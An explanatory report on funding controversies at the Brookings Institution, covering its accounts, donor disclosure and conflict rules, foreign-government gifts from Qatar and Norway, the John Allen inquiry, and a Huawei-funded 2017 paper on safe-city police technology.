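# Funding controversies at the Brookings Institution: foreign governments, Huawei and technology companies

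## Who pays for Brookings, and what do its rules require?

The Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that researches public policy and tries to inform policymakers. It has research programmes on economics, foreign policy, governance, global development and American cities. Its Center for Technology Innovation publishes much of its work on technology and AI policy, and its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET) coordinates AI work across the institution. According to Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a bipartisan House task force on AI cited Brookings articles in its December 2024 report, and federal regulators cited a Brookings senior fellow when they proposed disclosure rules for AI-generated political advertising. Brookings also credits a dialogue between its scholars and Tsinghua University in Beijing with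 shaping the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Legislators who read a Brookings paper on AI or China rarely have time to redo the analysis, so they have to trust that nobody with a stake in the conclusions influenced them.

Critics have questioned whether Brookings can be trusted because it has taken money from foreign governments, the Chinese company Huawei and large American technology companies. They often conflate three claims: that Brookings received the money, that it disclosed the money poorly, and that the money changed the research. Accounts and donor lists can show what Brookings received and how openly it reported it, but not whether a gift altered a paper.

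### The accounts

In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 June, Brookings had operating revenue of $105.9 million. Of this, $78.2 million (about 74%) came from contributions, grants and contracts. Another $23.0 million was investment return, allocated yearly from a $485.7 million portfolio. The remaining $4.7 million came from fees, book sales, interest and other income. The balance-sheet totals in the financial statements from Brookings (2025) match those in the annual report.

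Donors restricted $52.7 million of the $78.2 million, roughly two thirds, meaning that they tied it to a purpose, programme or period. Most foundation grants work this way, and there is nothing improper in it. Brookings' *Donor FAQs* (2023) invited prospective donors to give general support, choose a programme or centre, or direct a gift to "a specific area of policy research that interests you". The accounts do not break the restricted money down by donor or subject, so readers cannot tell from them how strict the conditions were.

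The investments give Brookings as a whole some protection against a donor who withdraws support in anger. It ended the year with net assets of $509.9 million, although $236.7 million of that was also under donor restrictions. A single research centre's protection depends on its own grants, which the accounts do not break down by centre.

### The donor lists

Brookings has published a list of its donors every year since 1983. The current list, called the "Honor Roll" in the annual report, gives a range for each donor's contributions instead of an exact sum. In fiscal 2025, Amazon and Sweden's foreign ministry were both listed between $500,000 and $999,999, so either could have given almost twice as much as the other. The highest range is $2 million or more. The list doesn't include the purpose of any gift, so readers can't tell whether Amazon's money paid for AI research, work on cities or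 general operating costs.

Brookings' donor guidelines require a report or event that a specific funder made possible to acknowledge that funder. These acknowledgments are often more useful than the annual donor list because they link a funder to a particular piece of work, but general support can't be traced this way.

Companies, corporate foundations and governments, foreign or domestic, cannot give anonymously. Individuals and other foundations can ask to, and Brookings decides case by case, though it says it prefers to refuse. Its fiscal 2025 list still has twelve anonymous entries of $100,000 or more, which total at least $5.25 million based on the lower limits of their bands. Because the rule depends on who legally makes the gift, a technology company must be named, but its founder could request anonymity when giving personally or through a family foundation. Nothing in the list indicates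 that any founder has done so.

US law does not require think tanks to disclose their funders. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, urged them to do so voluntarily in *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*. By that standard, Brookings discloses a good deal. The Quincy Institute also runs a public database of funding at 50 institutions, which tracks money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors but has no separate category for technology companies.

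### What Congress asks of witnesses

Brookings compiles another list twice a year because its scholars testify before the House of Representatives. House Rule XI, clause 2(g), requires anyone who testifies in a non-governmental capacity to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose federal grants and contracts, as well as contracts, grants or payments that originated with a foreign government. The rule covers money related to the subject of the hearing that the witness, or an organisation the witness represents, received in the past 36 months. Witnesses must give the amounts and, for foreign payments, the country. On the House's witness form (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), they must also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Committees are supposed to post these disclosures 24 hours before the hearing where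 practicable. The House carried its standing rules into the current Congress with *H. Res. 5* in January 2025.

The House added the foreign-government clause in 2015. In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) traced the clause to the reaction to a 2014 New York Times report on foreign governments' gifts to think tanks.

Brookings' half-yearly list, most recently for July to December 2025, reports contributions in bands like those in the annual report. It includes companies and foundations, which the House rule doesn't cover, so a scholar who testifies on AI regulation doesn't have to mention a gift from Amazon or Google under the foreign-payments clause. But the list is vaguer than a witness form because it gives bands instead of amounts and doesn't match donors to hearings, though Brookings acknowledges that some contributions may relate to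 the subjects of hearings.

POGO reviewed the disclosure forms filed with the Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and Appropriations committees and concluded that the rule falls short of full disclosure of foreign conflicts of interest. Each committee has to enforce the rule for its own witnesses. Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues, reporting for the Investigative Reporting Workshop, found that expert witnesses often disclosed far less than the rule requires, and Responsible Statecraft has described a loophole that lets witnesses avoid disclosure. Part of the difficulty is the rule's use of the word "represents". Brookings takes no institutional positions and its scholars speak for themselves, so a scholar could argue that he represents no organisation and need not report his employer's funders. The half-yearly list partly makes up for this if committee staff check it.

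### Rules for scholars and donors

Brookings's published independence rules give scholars final authority over their work, including its methodology, analysis, conclusions and presentation. Staff may not lobby, promote a donor's interests, or let an outsider predetermine a recommendation. The rules address influence over a study's findings more fully than influence over the choice of its subject, where a restricted gift has its most obvious effect.

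Brookings also refuses proprietary research, which a client commissions for its own use. Strobe Talbott, then its president, defended this policy in *Brookings President*, a 2014 reply to the Times in The New Republic, arguing that a think tank may work "with" governments but must never work "for" them. The distinction is sound but limited, because a project can be public and carry a scholar's honest views and still exist only because a government wanted it.

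Brookings internally reviews every prospective funding source and its terms for scholarly independence and compliance with lobbying, foreign agent and disclosure laws. It does not publish the resulting contracts and grant agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular agreement meets its published standards.

A separate set of rules deals with scholars' private interests. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2008), last revised on 16 July 2025, turns on the idea of a "Material Interest". A person has one in an outside organisation if he or she, or to his or her knowledge an immediate family member:

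- serves as its director, officer or employee;
- owns more than 5% of it;
- receives compensation from it; or
- owes it money.

Employees and resident scholars need prior written approval from their vice president and the general counsel's office before they hold a Material Interest in a supplier to Brookings, in an organisation that directly funds their own Brookings work, or in any other party where a conflict could arise. The 5% threshold is very high for a large listed company. A scholar could own millions of dollars of Amazon stock and still be far below it. That holding would be covered only by the policy's general definition of a conflict, which includes any interest that improperly influences a person's work or appears to.

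Scholars also need prior approval for paid consulting or lobbying related to their Brookings work, for related outside activity that pays more than $15,000, for board seats, and for advisory roles with any government. Scholars who consult must name their individual clients. Gifts from an organisation that a scholar deals with may not exceed $150 in total, but travel and meals for Brookings business, including "donor cultivation", do not count towards the limit. Scholars may keep honoraria for talks and articles unless the payer directly funds their Brookings work. They must list relevant outside activities that needed approval on their public expert pages within 30 days, and ordinarily keep them there for at least a year after the activity ends. The general counsel's office can waive publication in rare cases for legal, safety or security reasons.

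Nonresident scholars, who hold a Brookings title but are based elsewhere, face lighter rules. They declare outside activities once a year and again when they publish with Brookings, and they need approval only for activities that could present a conflict. These rules apply to much of Brookings's AI work because much of it comes from nonresidents. For example, a nonresident scholar testified to a House subcommittee on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race" in May 2025.

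Authors with no Brookings affiliation fill in the form attached to Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors*. They must state who paid for the work, whether they or close relatives have received more than $10,000 from an interested party, and what positions they hold with such parties. They must also state whether any outsider had the right to review the text before it circulated, and whether they have acted as a lobbyist or foreign agent within the past year. Brookings may print the interests it considers relevant alongside the article, but does not promise to.

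Brookings enforces its rules internally. Vice presidents and the general counsel's office make most decisions, the president decides when they cannot, and the board's chairs handle conflicts that involve the president. Staff can report misconduct through an anonymous hotline, and penalties go up to dismissal. The board has fiduciary responsibility for the institution, and some of its members are also major donors. Phil Knight, a lifetime trustee, and the family foundation of Glenn Hutchins, the board's co-chair, both appear in the top giving band for fiscal 2025. Readers who suspect a breach can complain, but Brookings says its published policies create no legal or contractual rights that they could enforce.

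### Foreign money and the law on foreign agents

Brookings applies extra tests to foreign funders. It weighs, among other things, a funder's democratic status and its record of support for independent research, civil society, the rule of law and human rights, but publishes no score that a government must reach. A foreign funder must also accept Brookings' research independence principles in writing or otherwise "acknowledge and agree" to them before the money comes. Brookings says foreign governments typically provide less than 5% of its financial support.

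One of those principles concerns the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). The act requires people who act in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. It does not forbid the activity. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a foreign principal can be a foreign government, political party or company, or almost any person abroad. ICNL (2026), a legal organisation that advises nonprofits, explains that people must register if they are agents of a foreign principal, engage in a covered activity and qualify for no exemption. Covered activities include public relations, handling money for the principal, representing it before officials, and "political activities", which include attempts to influence the American public on policy.

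Foreign funding alone does not require a recipient to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Registration depends on whether the recipient acts at the funder's order or request, or under its direction or control. Congress did not define "request", and Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) warns that a literal reading could cover think tanks and universities.

The exemptions cover diplomats, lawyers who represent a disclosed client in court, humanitarian fundraising, private commercial activity, and agents already registered as lobbyists, so long as no foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. An academic exemption also exists, but it lapses once the work includes political activities for the foreign principal, which makes it unreliable for an institute that exists to influence policy. The exemption for activities that do not predominantly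 serve a foreign interest fits better. In a March 2024 opinion, the Justice Department applied it to an American nonprofit with a foreign grant because no foreign government directed the work, the work furthered the nonprofit's own objectives, and the foreign funder had no significant influence over it.

Wilful violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) carry up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage, but in September 2026 the Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties, after what the law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, called a relatively quiet period. New regulations are pending, and Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department expects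 to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms rely on. Brookings prohibits any activity that would require registration and makes FARA training mandatory.

### How money can matter

A donor who dictates findings breaks almost every rule above. Proof of this would be a contract that specifies a conclusion or gives the funder a veto, an email in which the funder demands a change, or successive drafts in which a criticism disappears after the funder has seen it. A paper that favors a donor is not proof, since its author may believe what it says.

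Donors can influence the choice of topics without anyone committing misconduct. Every study can be honest while the institution produces a great deal on the questions donors care about and little on the rest. Detecting this would require comparing the research agenda before and after a large gift, matching restricted grants to projects, and looking at the proposals that never found a funder. Public records allow only a very rough version of this analysis.

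Some donors may care less about the research than about access to officials. A company could get what it wants from a dinner without changing anything Brookings publishes. In its 2023 guide for donors, Brookings offers its donor groups private events and briefings with scholars, many of whom have served in government or may return to it. Guest lists, calendars and emails requesting introductions could show whether donors also get access to serving officials.

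Self-censorship, when a scholar avoids a subject or criticism for fear of losing a funder, is the hardest to establish because nobody has to give an instruction. The best direct evidence is testimony from current or former scholars about what they dropped and why. Without it, one can compare how the same scholars wrote about a funder before, during and after its support. A simple comparison between funded and unfunded scholars is weaker because donors tend to pick people who already agree with them. The published record also doesn't show whether a scholar was afraid to criticise a funder or never wanted to.

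## What did foreign governments pay for, and what happened afterwards?

Most criticism of foreign money at Brookings goes back to a New York Times investigation of September 2014, *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*. Lipton, Williams and Confessore gathered think tanks' disclosures, US public records and the lobbying reports that foreign governments' representatives file with American officials. They also obtained emails and agreements under Norway's unusually broad open-records law, interviewed scholars and executives, and showed documents to lawyers who specialise in the Foreign Agents Registration Act. They counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and government officials that had given to 28 American research organisations since 2011. The gifts and commitments came to at least $92 million over four years, and the reporters were sure the real total was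 higher.

The most explicit contract in the article was between Norway's foreign ministry and the Center for Global Development, another Washington think tank. The ministry had agreed to pay the think tank $5 million, and the project documents included a request that it persuade US officials to double spending on forest protection to $500 million a year. The reporters quoted nothing like this about Brookings. Their evidence about Brookings concerned a research centre in Qatar, help with meetings in Washington, and a donor that suspended its support.

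### Qatar and the Doha centre

Qatar was Brookings' largest foreign donor. In 2013 it agreed to give $14.8 million over four years, which helped fund the Brookings Doha Center, a branch in Qatar's capital, and a project on US relations with the Islamic world. Brookings would probably not have run a centre in Doha without Qatari money, which is good evidence that Qatar influenced its choice of topics.

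When Brookings and Qatar revised an earlier agreement in 2012, Qatar's foreign ministry announced on its website that the centre would help in "reflecting the bright image of Qatar in the international media". Brookings officials acknowledged that they met Qatari officials regularly to discuss the centre's activities and budget, and that a former Qatari prime minister sat on its advisory board. The announcement shows what the ministry thought it was buying, but it is much weaker evidence of what the scholars wrote, because a ministry that has just spent public money has reason to boast about the return.

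The most damaging testimony came from Saleem Ali, one of the centre's first visiting fellows, who said he learned in his job interview that his papers could not criticise the Qatari government. He called the subject a "no-go zone" under an unwritten policy, and warned that members of Congress who used Brookings reports were "not getting the full story", even if they were not getting a false one. If he is right, this went further than self-censorship because someone had given him an instruction, but he did not say that anyone had told him what to conclude.

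Brookings executives replied that strict internal policies kept funders' views out of the research. They pointed to Doha papers that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its role in supporting militants in Syria. The Syria criticism is stronger evidence because it concerned Qatar's foreign policy. The papers show there was no total ban on criticism when they appeared, but they don't refute Ali, who was there early on. Managers could have relaxed the rule as the centre grew, or applied it unevenly. We also can't tell from a handful of published papers how many others scholars decided not to propose.

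### Norway, and a donor with Turkish ties

The evidence on Norway concerns access to officials and is better documented, because much of it comes from government records. In 2010 Bruce Jones, a Brookings senior fellow, offered to contact the State Department to help arrange a meeting for a senior Norwegian official, who wanted to discuss Norway's role as a "middle power" and partner of the United States. In April 2013 Brookings organised an event at which one of Norway's top Arctic officials sat next to the State Department's senior Arctic official and repeated Norway's priorities for oil exploration. In June 2014 Norway signed an agreement to give Brookings another $4 million, just before its foreign minister spoke there and called the relationship "mutually beneficial".

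An internal report commissioned by Norway's foreign ministry described funding powerful think tanks as one way for a small country to gain access to politicians, bureaucrats and experts who are otherwise hard to reach. It added that some Washington think tanks were openly conveying that they could "service only those foreign governments that provide funding", though the passage that Lipton and colleagues quoted did not name those think tanks.

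William Antholis, then Brookings' managing director, said that if scholars helped Norway's foreign policy, it was only because their own research had led them to the same position. "The scholars are their own agents," he said. His defense answers the charge that Norway bought conclusions, which the Norwegian documents don't support anyway, but not the charge about access, because an offer to arrange a meeting is a service to a donor whatever the scholar believes.

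Martin Indyk, who directed the foreign policy programme, replied more convincingly that Brookings' business was to influence policy with independent research, which required engaging policymakers. Scholars do talk to officials constantly, and Jones might have made the same offer to a country that gave nothing. Finding out would require comparing the favours Brookings did for donors with those it did for other governments, which the article does not do.

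Three FARA specialists told the Times that Brookings and the Center for Global Development appeared to have acted for Norway in ways that merited registration as foreign agents. Ona Dosunmu, Brookings' general counsel, reviewed the same documents and called this view a misreading of the law. Much depends on whether Brookings acted at Norway's request. The email about the State Department meeting is probably the strongest evidence for the specialists' view, because the act covers representing a foreign government's interests before officials. But Jones made an offer, and the article doesn't establish that Norway had asked for it or that a grant required it.

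The article describes one case in which a Brookings donor visibly reacted to criticism. The donor, which appeared to be linked to Turkey's government, suspended its funding after a scholar criticised the country. A Brookings scholar who spoke anonymously said the suspension had sent a message, and that "it is the self-censorship that really affects us over time". This is direct testimony of self-censorship, but outsiders can't check it because the article names neither the donor nor the scholars. The episode also counts somewhat in Brookings' favour, since a scholar did criticise Turkey and Brookings lost funding as a result.

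Strobe Talbott, Brookings' president, rejected the Times's premise and disputed its accuracy in The New Republic. He was also answering the journalist John Judis's argument that foreign-government money inherently corrupts American democracy. Talbott wrote that Brookings relied on donations with "no strings attached" and refused what its staff called "Jeopardy Research", in which the donor supplies the answer and the scholar designs the question. He said much of the foreign governments' money paid for Brookings' centres in the Middle East and Asia, and for events where experts met officials from the US and other governments.

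This is a reasonable defence against the charge that governments dictated findings, and the Times had no document in which a government told Brookings what to conclude. But Talbott came close to confirming what the Times reported about access, since a government that pays for an event with American officials gets time with them.

### When did the Qatari money stop?

Brookings says it chose in early 2017 not to renew its funding from Qatar, but its donor lists show that Qatar kept giving for years. Qatar's embassy was in the highest giving band, $2 million or more, in the lists for fiscal 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2018. Fiscal 2018 began in July 2017, after the decision. The embassy then gave between $1 million and $1,999,999 in the second half of 2018, according to the 2019 list, and between $250,000 and $499,999 in the second half of 2019, according to the 2020 list.

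Brookings received at least $3.25 million from Qatar after June 2017, based on the lower limits of these bands. The fiscal 2018 list gives its end date as December 2018, which is probably a misprint because a separate list covers the second half of that year. If the date is right, the two lists overlap and the minimum falls to $2.25 million.

Brookings' statement can still be literally true. A decision not to renew an agreement doesn't cancel money already promised, and the last instalments of the 2013 agreement could have arrived late. But the second half of 2019 was more than two years after the decision and about six years after the agreement, so a reader told only that Brookings did not renew in early 2017 would get the wrong idea of when the money stopped. Press reports of a new agreement in May 2017, if correct, contradict Brookings' account. The lists don't show which agreement a payment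 came under, but Brookings could settle the question by publishing the agreements and a schedule of payments.

Qatar does not appear among the fiscal 2025 donors, and Brookings says it now receives nothing from the country. Brookings ended its only research grant from Saudi Arabia in 2018, citing the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In 2019 it decided to separate formally from its three overseas centres, which it explained as a move away from physical offices in a digital age. It has since closed the Doha centre, which it had established in 2007. Neither explanation amounts to an admission that a donor had interfered with research.

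### The inquiry into John Allen

Brookings faced another controversy over Qatar in June 2022, involving its president, John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. The FBI had seized his electronic data, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2022). In court filings, the authorities alleged that he had made false statements and withheld "incriminating" documents about his role in an illegal lobbying campaign for Qatar. Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan, pleaded guilty to federal charges in the same investigation.

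According to Responsible Statecraft's *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022), Allen allegedly used his Brookings email account for the lobbying, at the height of a Saudi and Emirati embargo against Qatar. He went on administrative leave and resigned on 12 June. Brookings said he resigned so that it could pursue its mission "without distraction".

The inquiry ended without charges. Allen's lawyer announced in early 2023 that the Justice Department had closed it, and an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed this to the Associated Press. The department declined to comment, so we don't know why it closed the inquiry.

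The case is weak evidence about Brookings' research. The accusation concerned Allen's personal efforts to influence the US government, and the FBI made it in a search warrant application, which sets out investigators' suspicions without giving the suspect a chance to reply. Even if every allegation were true, Qatar's use of a well-connected man to seek access wouldn't show that its grants changed a Brookings paper.

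### How much did foreign governments give?

Freeman (2020) later examined foreign funding at 50 leading think tanks from 2014 to 2018 in *Foreign Funding of Think Tanks in America*, a report for the Center for International Policy, a nonprofit that advocates changes in US foreign policy. Brookings came third with at least $27.35 million from 22 foreign sources, behind the World Resources Institute ($63 million) and the Center for Global Development ($37.58 million). Most of Brookings' sources were Western democracies, and some were international bodies such as the Inter-American Development Bank. Freeman disclosed that his partner worked at Brookings, that he co-organised a project there, and that his own organisation had received more than $2 million from Norway.

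When a think tank gave only a band for a donation, Freeman counted the lower limit, so his totals are minimums. Four years of Qatari donations in the top band, for example, would count as $8 million, a little over half of the $14.8 million that Qatar had promised. Freeman also erred in the other direction when he wrote that some estimates put Qatar's contribution in the top band "as high as $14 million". That reads like an annual figure, but the Times article he cited gave $14.8 million for four years.

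He also looked at what Brookings scholars wrote about the United Arab Emirates, which had given Brookings at least $4 million. One scholar called the Saudi and Emirati strategy in Yemen "disastrous". In December 2019, another recommended the Emirati economic strategy as a model for Africa without mentioning money laundering or the abuse of migrant workers. The Yemen criticism makes a general ban on criticizing the Emirates unlikely. The omissions in the Africa article are consistent with self-censorship, but short articles leave things out for many other reasons.

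The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in 2025, covered the next five years, 2019 to 2023. It ranked Brookings second, with at least $17.1 million, behind the Atlantic Council with $20.8 million. It also used lower limits, and it included money from NATO, the United Nations, and companies that governments own or control. It states that none of its data implied causation. The two counts use different definitions of foreign money, so the apparent fall from about $5.5 million a year to $3.4 million is only approximate.

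By March 2026 the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker* (2026) put Brookings' total since 2019 at $18.5 million, the third highest after the Atlantic Council ($25.3 million) and the German Marshall Fund ($19.6 million). If the institute did not revise its earlier figures, the update added about $1.4 million to Brookings' previous total.

These rankings partly penalize think tanks for disclosing their donors. The Quincy Institute's press release on the update, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), reported that about 40% of think tanks disclose no donors. Brookings ranks above them however much funding they receive. The release also suggested that such funding "might explain" why many think tanks backed the war against Iran, which goes well beyond what the institute had said its data could support.

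### Is it really less than 5%?

Brookings says that foreign governments now typically provide less than 5% of its overall financial support. We can check this roughly against the Brookings donor list for fiscal 2025, which includes ten foreign government bodies:

- Sweden's foreign ministry gave $500,000 to $999,999.
- Norway's foreign ministry, Britain's business department, Japan's aid agency, the Korea Development Institute and Taiwan's representative office each gave $250,000 to $499,999.
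- The Korea Foundation gave $100,000 to $249,999.
- The Danish and French embassies each gave $50,000 to $99,999.
- The Japan Air Self Defense Force gave $25,000 to $49,999.

Together they gave between $1.98 million and $4.00 million. Whether that is less than 5% depends on which total it is compared with and which other donors count as governments. Two contributions are debatable. Equinor, an energy company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, gave $100,000 to $249,999. The Global Partnership for Education, an international fund, and Canada's publicly funded International Development Research Centre jointly gave an education grant of between $1 million and $1,999,999.

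| Donors counted | Total | Share of contributions, grants and contracts ($78.2m) | Share of operating revenue ($105.9m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten government bodies | $1.98m–$4.00m | 2.5–5.1% | 1.9–3.8% |
| The ten and Equinor | $2.08m–$4.25m | 2.7–5.4% | 2.0–4.0% |
| The ten and the education grant | $2.98m–$6.00m | 3.8–7.7% | 2.8–5.7% |
| The ten, Equinor and the education grant | $3.08m–$6.25m | 3.9–8.0% | 2.9–5.9% |

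The statement is well supported on the narrowest count. The ten bodies would exceed 5% of contributions only if their combined gifts were within about $92,000 of the maximum their donation bands allow. With the education grant included, the midpoint of the range is above 5% of contributions (5.7%) but below 5% of operating revenue (4.2%).

Contributions seem the fairer denominator, because "financial support" normally means money given by others, while operating revenue also includes returns on Brookings' own investments. The education grant is harder to classify because part of it comes from an international fund that serves no single government's foreign policy, and Brookings does not say whether it counts such money as foreign government funding.

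The statement describes the present, and the share was probably higher in the past. Qatar's average of $3.7 million a year would alone equal 4.7% of the contributions Brookings received in fiscal 2025. In the second half of 2019, foreign governments and their agencies gave at least $3.4 million, including at least $2 million from Germany. In the second half of 2025, Brookings listed no foreign government in any donation band of $500,000 or more.

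Funding that is a small share of Brookings' total income can be a large share of one programme's. The Foreign Policy programme spent $15.4 million in fiscal 2025. If all the money from the ten government bodies had gone to that programme, it would have covered between 13% and 26% of its spending, but some surely went to other programmes, so the real share was lower.

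## What is known about Huawei's donations?

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, helped pay for a paper on police technology that Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation published in October 2017. Darrell West, then a Brookings vice president and the centre's founding director, wrote *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation* (2017) with Dan Bernstein, a fellow at another research institute. "Safe city" is the industry's term for the cameras, sensors, networks and software it sells to police forces.

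The journalist Isaac Stone Fish criticised the arrangement in The Washington Post in December 2018. Lo wrote in *US hack leads the charge against China*, a hostile column in the South China Morning Post, that Stone Fish had accused Brookings of taking Huawei's money and praising Huawei technology that Chinese security forces used. Lo called the article "guilt-by-association". In January 2019 the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi wrote in *The Think-Tank Dilemma* that Brookings was under scrutiny for "six-figure donations" from Huawei. The paper gives no exact amount.

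Gifts of this size were ordinary for Huawei. US Education Department data list 156 donations to American universities from Huawei and its US research subsidiary, Futurewei, according to Newsweek's *US Universities Got Over $300M From Sanctioned China Entities* (2026). The donations totaled $42 million, an average of about $269,000 each.

### Did Brookings disclose the money?

Brookings disclosed Huawei's funding in the paper's opening pages, which include the sentence "Support for this publication was generously provided by Huawei". The charge of hidden funding is therefore wrong about this paper.

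Neither Huawei nor Futurewei appears in the donor list that the Brookings Institution prepared for the House for fiscal 2018, which began in July 2017, three months before the paper came out. The simplest explanation is that Huawei paid before that fiscal year, since grants usually arrive before the work they fund. Another is that Huawei was one of the anonymous donors. Brookings said in a footnote that it had granted anonymity only to donors whom the House rule did not cover, which could include a company. The list has anonymous entries in two six-figure bands, but nothing connects them to Huawei, and it would have been odd for Brookings to hide a donor in one document after thanking it in another. Brookings also cautioned that any omissions from the list were unintentional.

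These documents don't establish when the funding ended, either. If the fiscal 2018 list is complete and Huawei was not an anonymous donor, Huawei gave Brookings nothing that year, but it could have given again later.

### Did the paper favour Huawei?

West and Bernstein rated 17 cities on 24 indicators, with a maximum score of 120. Singapore scored 120, and Abuja scored lowest, at 68. They urged cities to invest in digital infrastructure, body cameras, data analytics and integrated command centres, where police bring together video, voice and data from many sources.

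The ranking had no obvious benefit for Huawei. It included no Chinese city, and the paper's table of companies that supply the rated cities lists competitors such as Cisco and NEC but not Huawei.

The case study of command centres in Lijiang, China, and Nairobi, Kenya, is much more troubling. West and Bernstein reported that police in Lijiang had installed a fast "eLTE" wireless network and estimated that accidents had since fallen by 50% and "emergency response efficiency" had risen by 30%. They quoted "a research report" on Lijiang and unnamed "analysts" on Nairobi. The only source linked on that page is a brochure on Huawei's website called "eLTE Success Stories", and the case study never mentions Huawei. Readers knew from the opening pages that Huawei had paid for the paper, but they had to follow the link to learn that the evidence also came from Huawei's marketing department.

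The paper also used Huawei material elsewhere. It named "a Huawei report" as the source of three estimates of how digital connectivity improves productivity, innovation and competitiveness, which fill three of the eight rows in its table of benefits. But it attributed a forecast that the safe-city market would grow from $5.6 billion in 2015 to $8.5 billion in 2019 only to "analysts", with a link to the same Huawei publication.

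The paper also seems to get the location wrong. It describes Lijiang as a city in Yunnan province whose police patrol 83 kilometres of the Li River, but that river, also called Lijiang in Chinese, is in Guangxi, roughly 1,000 kilometres to the east. The paper apparently merges two places with similar names, which suggests that nobody checked the story against a source other than the vendor.

Some of this was carelessness. The paper puts London's public safety spending at $6.30 per resident, but its own figures ($5.47 billion and 8.6 million people) give about $636. The table's figures for the other three cities are also wrong by a factor of about 100, and the mistake doesn't benefit any donor.

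Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the choice of examples. Lijiang and Nairobi are not among the 17 rated cities, unlike Amsterdam, Bangkok and Bogota, the subjects of the other case studies. The authors probably took both from Huawei's brochure. Only emails or drafts would show whether Huawei suggested them or the authors found the brochure themselves.

The Amsterdam and Bangkok studies also report what critics said about the technology. The Bogota study and the one on Lijiang and Nairobi report no criticism.

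Lo defended the Lijiang system as a way to prevent drownings and illegal dumping on a river popular with tourists. Policing a river isn't sinister, although West and Bernstein described a somewhat wider purpose, including managing crowds and reducing "illegal and criminal acts". Lo's defence doesn't address the use of a funder's brochure as research.

In its standard statement at the front of the paper, Brookings says that the conclusions are solely the authors' and that its value lies in its commitment to "quality, independence, and impact". The authors may well have written the conclusions themselves, but even a completely free author can rely on poor evidence that the funder happens to provide.

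Independent evidence cast doubt on some of Huawei's claims about Kenya. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, examined Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its systems covered. Kenya's police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the equipment was installed. West and Bernstein did not repeat the 46% figure. They claimed that the Nairobi system had improved police efficiency and emergency responses, but gave no measurements of either. Crime rates are a poor test of that claim.

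### How Huawei used the paper

Huawei publicised the report at its Asia Pacific Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur in November 2017. Its press release, *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017), quoted West, who listed "privacy and security concerns" among the barriers city leaders had to overcome. A Huawei senior vice president hoped the report would push governments to invest in public safety and offered them "tailor-made solutions". The release did not mention that Huawei had helped pay for the report.

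Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Jakarta had ranked in the lower half, and West and Bernstein had written that such cities "need help in their innovation practices". This was useful to Huawei, which sold that help, even though the table of suppliers did not list it. The press release is good evidence of what Huawei gained from the paper, but not that Huawei asked for any particular finding.

### Why this donor attracted so much attention

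Stone Fish's article appeared at a bad time for Huawei. Canada had detained Meng Wanzhou, its chief financial officer and the founder's daughter, on a US warrant in 2018. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019 (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Meng.

In November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of offences that included sanctions violations, money laundering and stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). Telecompaper's *Huawei loses US criminal case over trade thefts and bank fraud* names Futurewei as one of the three. The jury returned guilty verdicts on 10 of 12 counts but acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge,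 and Huawei plans to appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, 2026). None of the reported charges concerned gifts to think tanks, and it would be unfair to judge a decision Brookings had made by 2017 on a verdict reached nine years later.

The other reason was the dispute over who controls Huawei. According to Hawes's *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, the company describes itself as a private firm controlled by its employees, with no ties to the Chinese military and no government influence beyond normal regulation. A trade union committee holds nearly all the shares, and scholars disagree about whether this is employee ownership or closer to state ownership.

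Huawei's ownership may matter less than Chinese law. When the Justice Department announced two indictments of Huawei in January 2019, the FBI director, Christopher Wray, said that China's Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese companies to give the government access to their data. CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019) also records his statement that the indictments alleged no illegal conduct by the Chinese Communist Party.

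An ordinary company that funds research on its market wants sales, and readers can take that into account. But if the Chinese state can direct Huawei, a gift from the company might also serve the state's interests, and readers of a Brookings paper have no way to tell whether it does.

### What the Peterson Institute did

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, another Washington think tank, also took money from Huawei, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Huawei-Funded Think Tank Takes Aim at Top China Hawk*. The institute's president, Adam Posen, told the Free Beacon that Peterson "essentially fired" Huawei as a donor in 2018, when the extent of the security threat became public. He also said the money wasn't tied to specific research.

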